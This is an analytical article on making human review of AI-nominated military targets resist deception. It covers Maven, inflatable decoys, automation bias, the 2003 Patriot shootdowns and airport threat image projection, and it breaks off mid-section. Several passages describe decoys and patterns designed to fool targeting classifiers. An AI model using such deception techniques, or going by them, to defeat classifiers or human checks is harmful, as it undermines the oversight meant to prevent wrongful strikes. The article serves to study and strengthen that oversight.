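# Making human review of machine-selected targets effective against deception

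## How a machine-selected target is reviewed and how deception gets through

For decades, militaries have used computer programs to help choose targets. Older programs follow fixed rules, such as working out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data and can pick out possible targets in drone and satellite imagery (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). A person then approves or refuses each target the software proposes. Until then, the proposed object or person is a nomination.

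The best-documented system of this kind is the American Maven Smart System. It is the flagship software from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces, and it runs on a platform from the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

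Human approval separates decision-support software from an autonomous weapon, which can identify and attack a target by itself. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, but with decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, it causes harm only if a human acts on it. The person is therefore a safeguard in principle, though Blanchard and Bruun also warn that the person can become a "passive approver" of whatever the software recommends.

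Adversarial deception is anything an opponent does to make targeting software misclassify an object, such as building a plywood radar, painting a pattern or sending a false radio signal. Maurin (2026), who served in the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. He concedes that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. There are many reports from the war in Ukraine of decoys fooling people, but much less public evidence of decoys fooling targeting software in combat.

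### One nomination, from sensor to strike

In August 2024 Russian forces claimed to have destroyed a Ukrainian M270, a tracked vehicle that fires salvos of rockets. According to a Prague-based military blogger cited by Kyiv Post, they hit an inflatable copy made by the Czech firm Inflatech. In this account, the Russians lost sight of a real M270 after it fired and drove off. One of their drones then found what looked like the launcher among trees in Ukraine's Sumy region, and they fired an Iskander-M missile at it, at a cost of about $3 million. The Russians may not have used any software to select the target, but suppose a system that works like Maven had detected the same decoy.

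*Sensor.* A drone films the inflatable decoy. Inflatech's decoys contain metallic fibres that produce thermal, infrared and radar signatures close to those of the real vehicle, and small radio-controlled tracks let them move a little. For its inflatable Leopard 2 tank, the firm claims visible detail down to 0.2 metres and thermal detail down to 0.6 metres, and says the decoy looks real to a small reconnaissance drone from about 1,500 metres. Janes published these figures, but they come from the seller. A decoy may get by with less detail, though. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US Army air defence officers, explains that jamming and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, which lowers the detail a decoy needs.

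A classifier is a program that has learned from example images to label new ones. It processes the video and labels one patch a rocket launcher. Whether it would give a particular balloon that label has to be tested. Maurin hypothesizes that a new kind of decoy would work at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples of it would then label it a fake.

The label appears on the screen as an overlay, an annotation the machine draws on the picture. In Maven, the overlay is a yellow box. Commanders can also have the software list targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Rocket launchers presumably rank high, which is also why people make decoys of them.

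An analyst then checks the label. CSIS says that Maven makes this step quick and straightforward. That helps with most nominations, but the small details that reveal a decoy take time to find. The two air defence officers open with a scenario in which Russian bloggers review video of a strike on a Patriot air defence radar and notice a nonstandard generator, interceptors that seem to be made of wood, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck. With the M270, an analyst might ask whether a vehicle of about 25 tonnes left tracks on its way into the trees. To find out, the analyst would have to go back to the raw imagery (the sensor picture without the yellow box) or to earlier footage.

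*Legal and collateral checks.* The law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to verify the target. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection by autonomous weapons, divides that duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. The inflatable rocket launcher passes the legal characterisation because a rocket launcher is an obvious military objective. If it stands in a wood a few kilometres from the nearest village, an estimate of harm to civilians will not stop the attack either. The reviewer reconsiders what the object is only when assessing the reliability of the information. A legal adviser who accepts the analyst's label without question therefore adds little protection against decoys, however valuable the check is for other purposes.

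*Approval.* In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, one user selects the detected target, compares the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result in a single interface. Janes understands from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 that a military can automate parts of the software so that a human operator approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval over a phone or tablet link, and a phone is poorly suited to spotting a decoy such as a wooden missile.

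Reviewers do not always find out after a strike that the target was a decoy. Ukrainian teams stay near their fake Patriots, move them around, and tend to them after a hit, which gives the Russians false confidence in their own assessment. A reviewer who approved a strike on the balloon may therefore believe the approval was right and learn nothing from the mistake.

### False targets and hidden targets

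The balloon is a false target. The software nominates it, and the nomination goes to a person, who has at least a chance to refuse it.

Deception can also hide real targets. If an opponent disguises a launcher well enough, the software never nominates it. A reviewer who sees only nominations cannot catch that mistake, no matter how skilled or suspicious.

Decoys and concealment are often used together. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described how Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy launcher that Russian forces had deliberately left visible near better-concealed weapons. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and come across the dummy first. The brigade's spokesperson described a damaged tank that served the same purpose while the working tank sat in a shelter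 nearby. An analyst who spots the dummy saves a munition but has not found the gun that fired.

To catch hidden targets, someone has to search the imagery that the software left unmarked, and there is usually too much of it for that to be practical. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. A narrower search may be worth the time if real firing positions tend to lie close to dummies, because a reviewer who catches a decoy would then have reason to search the area around it.

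### Catching more, or only rejecting more

A deceived nomination is one that is wrong because the software was deceived. The reviewer's catch rate here is the share of deceived nominations that the reviewer detects. A false rejection occurs when the reviewer rejects a correct nomination, so a real launcher survives to fire again.

Neither number means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. So Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, to analyse the overseer's job with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong nominations from right ones. Response tendency, which the technical literature calls the criterion, is the readiness to object when in doubt. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the rate of false rejections, the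 standard formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them for people checking AI output, are

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the criterion. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A high *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

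In an invented case, 10 of 100 nominations are decoys. One reviewer catches 70% of the decoys and wrongly refuses 10% of the genuine targets. Another catches 90% and wrongly refuses 30%. The second looks much better on a test that counts only decoys caught, but *d′* is about 1.8 for both, so they are equally good at telling decoys from genuine targets. The second reviewer objects more readily, which catches two more decoys but wrongly refuses 18 more genuine targets.

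Measuring reviewers therefore requires counting both misses and false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It also notes that a test with few errors in it often yields a catch rate of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the formula infinite, and that the usual correction is to add one half to the number caught and one to the number of errors. A unit that plants three decoys a month will soon need this correction.

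*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from software and finds that a neutral tendency toward accepting it works best when person and machine are about equally accurate. Accepting more of the machine's advice helps when the machine is more accurate and can hurt when the person is. In targeting, the opponent can influence which is more accurate. A reviewer who is right to defer to a classifier on ordinary days may have very little reason to do so in a sector where the opponent has just set up a dozen decoy balloons, and may not know that anything has changed.

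Making all reviewers more suspicious can also help an opponent, who can gain when they reject real targets as well as when they miss decoys. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's rules on human oversight, warns that efforts to stop people trusting software too much could systematically bias them against its output, though it allows that overcorrection may suit the purpose of oversight better than undercorrection. That seems a fair preference where approving a strike can kill the wrong people. But a maker of inflatable decoys told Forces News, in *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, that his products are also useful when a drone operator recognises one, because they spread doubt, especially once somebody moves the decoy to a new spot.

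### The chance that a deception passes

For false targets, one formula governs the whole subject:

**share of deceptions that pass = chance that the deception fools the machine × chance that the reviewer accepts, given that it fooled the machine**

Halving either factor halves the result. Engineers can reduce the first by training better classifiers. Better-designed human review can reduce the second, which is the share of deceived nominations that reviewers miss (one minus the catch rate).

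Multiplying a reviewer's general error rate by the machine's does not give the chance that a decoy fools both, because the two do not fail independently. The reviewer sees only decoys that have already fooled the classifier, and those will tend to be the more convincing ones. If person and machine work from the same grainy video, whatever makes a balloon look like a launcher to one is likely to do so to the other. A painted pattern designed to fool a particular model could be the opposite case, since a human may see nothing launcher-like in it. A catch rate measured on one kind of deception is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and a catch rate for easy test items may be a poor guide to either.

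The second factor also has a limit. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), successful error detection depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. If nothing in the picture distinguishes the balloon from an M270, no amount of training will help the reviewer tell them apart. The reviewer can then only ask for another look from a different sensor or a lower altitude, if the procedure allows it.

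When the machine misses a hidden launcher, nothing reaches the reviewer. The second factor in the formula is therefore one, and every disguise that gets past the machine succeeds.

### Automation bias

The best-known reason for the second factor to be high is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, an analyst approves the boxed balloon although earlier footage shows two soldiers inflating it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst has the whole frame on screen but overlooks a launcher under netting because no box surrounds it. An analyst who never receives the unmarked frame also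 misses the launcher, but that is a workflow problem, and warning people about bias will not fix it.

In signal-detection terms, a box could impair review in two ways. It could lower sensitivity by drawing the eye away from the telltale details, or it could leave sensitivity unchanged and lower the amount of evidence a person wants before agreeing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes the second effect in systems that issue recommendations, where the machine's verdict of a match shifts the analyst's threshold for sufficient evidence. Better pictures help with sensitivity, while a shifted threshold calls for changes in when and how the software shows its verdict.

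### Borrowing evidence from airports and hospitals

Most of what researchers know about how people catch rare errors in images comes from airport X-ray screening and radiology. The screening term "threat" can be confusing here, because it corresponds to a nomination that results from deception, while a real enemy launcher corresponds to a harmless suitcase.

| | Airport X-ray | Mammogram reading | Target review |
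|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must find | A weapon in a bag | A cancer | A deceived nomination |
| Catch | Stops the bag | Recalls the patient | Refuses the balloon |
| Miss | Lets the weapon through | Clears the patient | Approves a strike on the balloon |
| False alarm | Stops a harmless bag | Recalls a healthy patient | Refuses a real launcher (false rejection) |

Two findings from these fields probably apply to target review in some form. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare (the prevalence effect), and they detect less the longer they spend on a monitoring task (the vigilance decrement). The exact figures are less likely to apply, because radiologists face no opponent and most studies of screeners only simulate one.

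Six measures might lower the chance that a reviewer accepts a deceived nomination, or at least reveal how high it is:

- injected test targets, fictional items with known answers in the live work stream
- limits on workload and on time at the screen
- second reviewers
- inspection of raw imagery
- training reviewers to question the machine
- red-team exercises that score person and machine together

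## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003: training crews to question the machine

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at them. In both cases the software showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and the people in charge accepted it as real.

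These were machine errors, not the result of an opponent's deception. A faulty transponder and overly broad software settings contributed to the first, and radar interference produced the second. But the crews faced the same problem as someone reviewing a target selected by a deceived machine. The system had mislabeled something, and nothing on the screen explained why. An opponent able to create such a false track on purpose would have caused the same problem.

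### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

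The software had based its classification on the aircraft's flight profile and its lack of response to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. A friendly aircraft's transponder is supposed to answer this radio signal from a ground station automatically, but the Tornado's did not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

The inquiry's findings suggest four things that might have corrected the crew:

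- *A second identification code.* Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. A transponder without power would presumably not have answered that either.
- *The wider air picture.* The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board of inquiry thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.
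- *The local threat.* The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- *More time.* As the Tornado's flight path changed, the software would probably have reclassified it.

Waiting was the only option the crew fully controlled, and the most frightening, since a real missile would have hit them. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Someone reviewing a suspected rocket launcher in a wood usually has less to fear from a delay. The launcher may drive away, but it is unlikely to be aiming at the reviewer.

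### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they apparently wanted a second look before the system could fire. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's internal work on crew vigilance after the incidents.

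On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but there was no missile. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge then ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back to its carrier.

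According to the Central Command findings reported by NBC News, however, the staff had to launch quickly because they believed a missile was coming. In both accounts, the second look that commanders had just added did not catch the error. A pause is of little use if people do not know what to check or what their next order will make the machine do.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

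### What the investigators blamed

The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. They included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing identification codes, the faulty transponder and the routing of aircraft. The board counted firing doctrine and crew training together as one factor. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

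The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, named three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Army's own board of inquiry was harsher about training. It criticized "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", as quoted in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006).

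Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be little else to shoot at by mistake. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot engaged Iraqi Scuds automatically, and the Army took this as a success. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

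A good record can also mislead a reviewer. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal misclassifications in millions of observations is a tiny error rate. But Patriot engaged only nine real ballistic missiles in the same period, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were of friendly aircraft. Reviewers see only the targets the machine selects, so they need to know how often those selections are wrong, and the machine's accuracy across everything it observes is nearly irrelevant to them.

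The effect of better training is harder to estimate. The British board found that a working encrypted transponder would by itself have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, whatever the crew believed about their software. The share of errors that crews caught also can't be calculated from these incidents, because the published inquiries cover the errors crews missed and give no count of the false tracks they recognised in time.

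### What the Army changed

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first responded by restricting the batteries rather than retraining their crews. It barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the coalition did not find out what harm the restriction might do. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

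The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach crews to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts its classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts the system can be wrong. But he also notes that courses did not become substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

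The Defense Science Board had asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", but Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that an anomaly soon becomes routine once it enters the syllabus. Crews learn to spot the false tracks of 2003 but are no better prepared for a new kind. Deception makes this problem worse, because an opponent has good reason to stop using a decoy that reviewers have learned to recognise.

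By 2019, Patriot crews had evidently learned not to trust the automation too readily. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 the most harmful. Automation bias averaged 3.0, and an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Most of the soldiers said that training had stressed the consequences of automation bias in firing decisions so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system.

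That is evidence about what soldiers believe, and a soldier with automation bias might well say the same. The technical specialists in the sample worried about automation bias more than the others did. The more experienced soldiers also linked it to fading vigilance on long shifts. These shifts typically last 12 to 24 hours in a theatre of operations and are difficult to reproduce in a course.

### How the Navy crews Aegis

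The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. It can also identify and engage targets automatically, yet Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy organised its people quite differently:

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of operating | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people, with separate automatic functions that the crew can switch on |
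| Who identifies a track | A small crew, with two people working the system directly | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors, who can still do the task by hand in automatic mode |
| What training stressed | Speed, drills and trust in the system | The possibility of equipment failure and the sailor's own responsibility |

A 1991 Navy training manual warned that a missing IFF reply might mean faulty equipment and instructed crews to have as many air units as possible look at the contact. The Tornado needed something close to this. But the manual also said that crews must assume the contact was an enemy if time ran out.

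The comparison makes it plausible that organisation affects how readily people accept a machine's answer, but it cannot isolate the effect of training, because a warship also differs from an isolated battery in its crew, sensors and communications. Requiring human approval did not guarantee independent judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did. Crews can also err by distrusting the machine. In 1988 an Aegis crew disregarded correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner, and more than ten years of subsequent Navy research pointed to training whole teams and teaching them to adapt to ambiguous situations.

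### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether military people defer to software. In May 2025, the researchers gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who did the same task in 2022.

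Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The person then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which all three features gave enough information to check the AI's advice.

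Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, gave predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, which means cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

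The cadets seem to have achieved this by better distinguishing good advice from bad, rather than by being more ready to object in general. The share of trials in which people failed to switch after correct advice was about the same for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). This measure is crude, though, because the number of trials suggests that it includes those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

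Training may not have produced the difference. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were already better at the task (77% correct in practice rounds, against 52% for the comparison group), knew more about AI, and took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. The researchers say they cannot prove training was the cause.

Two details of the experiment also limit how well its results apply to a targeting unit. The participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box from the start. Answering first may well protect people against automation bias, whether or not they have a military education. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), although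 past tests are a poor reason to trust the software on a decoy that they did not include.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Letting trainees experience a software failure might work better than telling them that software can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

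Those who had lived through missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and they followed wrong diagnoses just as often. Their distrust was specific to the function they had seen fail. (Instructions to two-person crews, in an experiment that belongs with second reviewers, had the opposite pattern: fewer errors of commission and no fewer of omission.)

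This result is discouraging for targeting, because approving a strike on a decoy is an error of commission. Exposure to missed alarms might help an analyst search for a launcher that the software overlooked, but it gives no reason to expect better scrutiny of one that the software marked. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers practise on false nominations instead. The Berlin experiment did not test this, since its trainees met only missed alarms, and it had so few participants that a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

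A bad experience with an automated aid may have a lasting effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before, and found that failures influenced people more strongly than good experiences did. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The cadet results are consistent with this, since the 8% figure is still above zero. Training may reduce the bias, but a unit should not plan as if it had removed it.

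What trainees practise on probably matters more than how often instructors tell them to be sceptical. Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching *situation-specific trust*, which means knowing when a particular system becomes unreliable and checking its output more carefully under those conditions. For a target classifier, these might be low-resolution video or a sector where the opponent has recently put out inflatable decoys. Finding them requires testing the system against realistic deceptions. In training, an instructor can also tell the reviewer immediately that an apparent launcher was a balloon, whereas after a real strike the reviewer may never find out.

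### The cost in time

Almost all of the cost comes before deployment. Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took people to qualify for jobs of this kind in the mid-2000s:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months, including maintenance training |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including time in the unit |
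| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

Matching the Israeli path would have taken nearly two more years per officer, because general expertise in a complicated job takes that long to build. A course on decoys for people who already read imagery well would be far shorter. As a rough guess, it might take several days, plus a few hours whenever the opponent introduces something new. Without those refreshers, reviewers trained on last year's decoys could be confident about the wrong details.

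Training adds no compulsory step to a review, so by default it causes almost no delay. But reviewers trained to doubt the machine will sometimes stop to check. If they spend two extra minutes on one nomination in ten, the average delay is 12 seconds per nomination. A unit will get little from the training if it sets a pace that leaves no time for those checks.

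## Airport threat image projection: planted threats that measure reviewers

Even a unit that trains its reviewers well will not know how many decoys they still approve, because a strike on a decoy can look like a success. Similarly, airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so an ordinary year of work doesn't show whether they would find one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

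TIP is meant to measure screeners and to help them find threats by making threats less rare. The evidence that it measures screeners is considerably better than the evidence that it helps them find threats.

### One fictional bomb, from library to feedback

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at one European airport:

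1. *Library.* The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with about 1,000 images of fictional threats. More than half were bombs, and the rest were guns, knives and other items. Each object appeared in four images from different angles, so a library held only about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.
2. *Projection.* The software picks a threat and a bag at random and draws the threat somewhere in the bag's image. Airports generally do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Here the figure was 2.9%, or about one bag in 35.
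3. *Response.* A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. *Feedback.* A message immediately shows whether the bag contained a fictional threat.
5. *Second look.* If it did, the software removes the threat and the screener examines the bag again, since the real contents still need checking. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
6. *Consequences.* The share of fictional threats that a screener catches becomes a score. European Union rules require extra training for anyone below a set minimum. At many airports such screeners can return to work only after passing an image test, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

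The screeners know that TIP is monitoring them, but not which bags it will alter.

### From radar watches to airport trials

The idea of planting artificial signals is older than airport security. After the Second World War, psychologists found that radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on, and some proposed adding artificial signals to keep the operators alert.

In the United States, the airport version grew out of a 1990 law that required the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of screening. By 1996 the agency was preparing trials at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes the planned trials in detail. It contains no results, but the task it describes is closer to target review than ordinary baggage screening is.

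The CTX 5000 automatically scanned checked baggage for explosives. When it found something suspicious, it outlined the region on the screen, and an operator decided whether the alarm was real. It raised many more false alarms than staff could check by hand, so most of the operator's work was correcting the machine. The worse mistake for a CTX operator was to dismiss a true alarm, whereas for a target reviewer it is to accept a false one.

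Cormier and Fobes wanted the system to insert two kinds of test image, bombs and harmless bags that had set off the alarm, each with the machine's outline already on it. A supervisor would control the mix. They also planned to compare how operators judged planted and natural false alarms. If operators called the planted ones suspect more often, something in the images probably revealed that they were tests.

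### Why rarity makes people miss things

In the best-known experiment on the prevalence effect, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

Professional screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe's group later gave newly trained American airport screeners five sets of bags. The fourth set contained many threats, and the others contained few. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

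Real threats are much rarer than 1%. A mobile game in which players search bags for 78 kinds of illegal item gives some idea of what happens at lower frequencies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

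When targets are rare, people seem to require more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report rare targets, with their criterion shifting by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

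Nominations caused by deception may be rare for weeks at a time. A reviewer who has just approved 200 genuine launchers can probably still see the seam on an inflatable decoy, but needs a more obvious seam before refusing the target.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. TIP avoids this by giving feedback only on fictional threats and on bags that the screener has already called suspicious. If a targeting unit gave its reviewers positive feedback on every confirmed hit, it would teach them that the machine is always right.

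### Whether planted threats cure the prevalence effect

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only when the group inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

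TIP spreads its threats out instead. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and students received no feedback on them. When the researchers scattered 50 planted trials, each with a T and feedback, among 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed very low. In a later experiment with two possible targets and an eye tracker, planted trials raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

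The eye tracker also showed that the planted trials worked by making students look earlier at shapes that resembled the target planted most often. Students did not examine more of the display. In another of the experiments, the benefit for this target persisted without feedback, which suggests that people were mainly responding to how common they thought it was.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less encouraging result. It compared planting targets with adding a second reader, at equal workload, using students who searched noisy images for simulated tumours. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the students caught more tumours with planted targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. They had become more willing to report a tumour but no better at telling which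 images contained one.

The difficulty of the search probably explains much of the difference. A T is easy to tell from an L once you look at it, so extra suspicion causes few errors. Chen and Howe's fuzzy discs were easy to confuse with the background, and extra suspicion produced many errors. A good inflatable launcher is hard to tell from a genuine one, as the discs were from the background, so planting decoys would probably make reviewers refuse more genuine launchers as well as more decoys.

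Both experiments also used many more planted targets than an airport does. Becker and colleagues raised the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas TIP leaves it at about 3%. Even 3% is far higher than the rate at which real bombs appear, and Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with airports that had not. But American performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is.

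### Four years of scores at one airport

The evidence for TIP as a measure is much stronger. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 TIP events (fictional threats shown to a screener) from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They first examined how many events are needed before a score is informative about the screener.

The problem is luck. One screener may get a pistol lying flat in a nearly empty tray, and another a bomb behind a laptop. With ten events each, the difference between their scores could be mostly chance. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

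$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here σ²_T is the variance of the screeners' true catch rates and σ²_e is the variance that chance adds. A reliability of 0 means the ranking is entirely due to chance, and 1 means chance has no effect on it.

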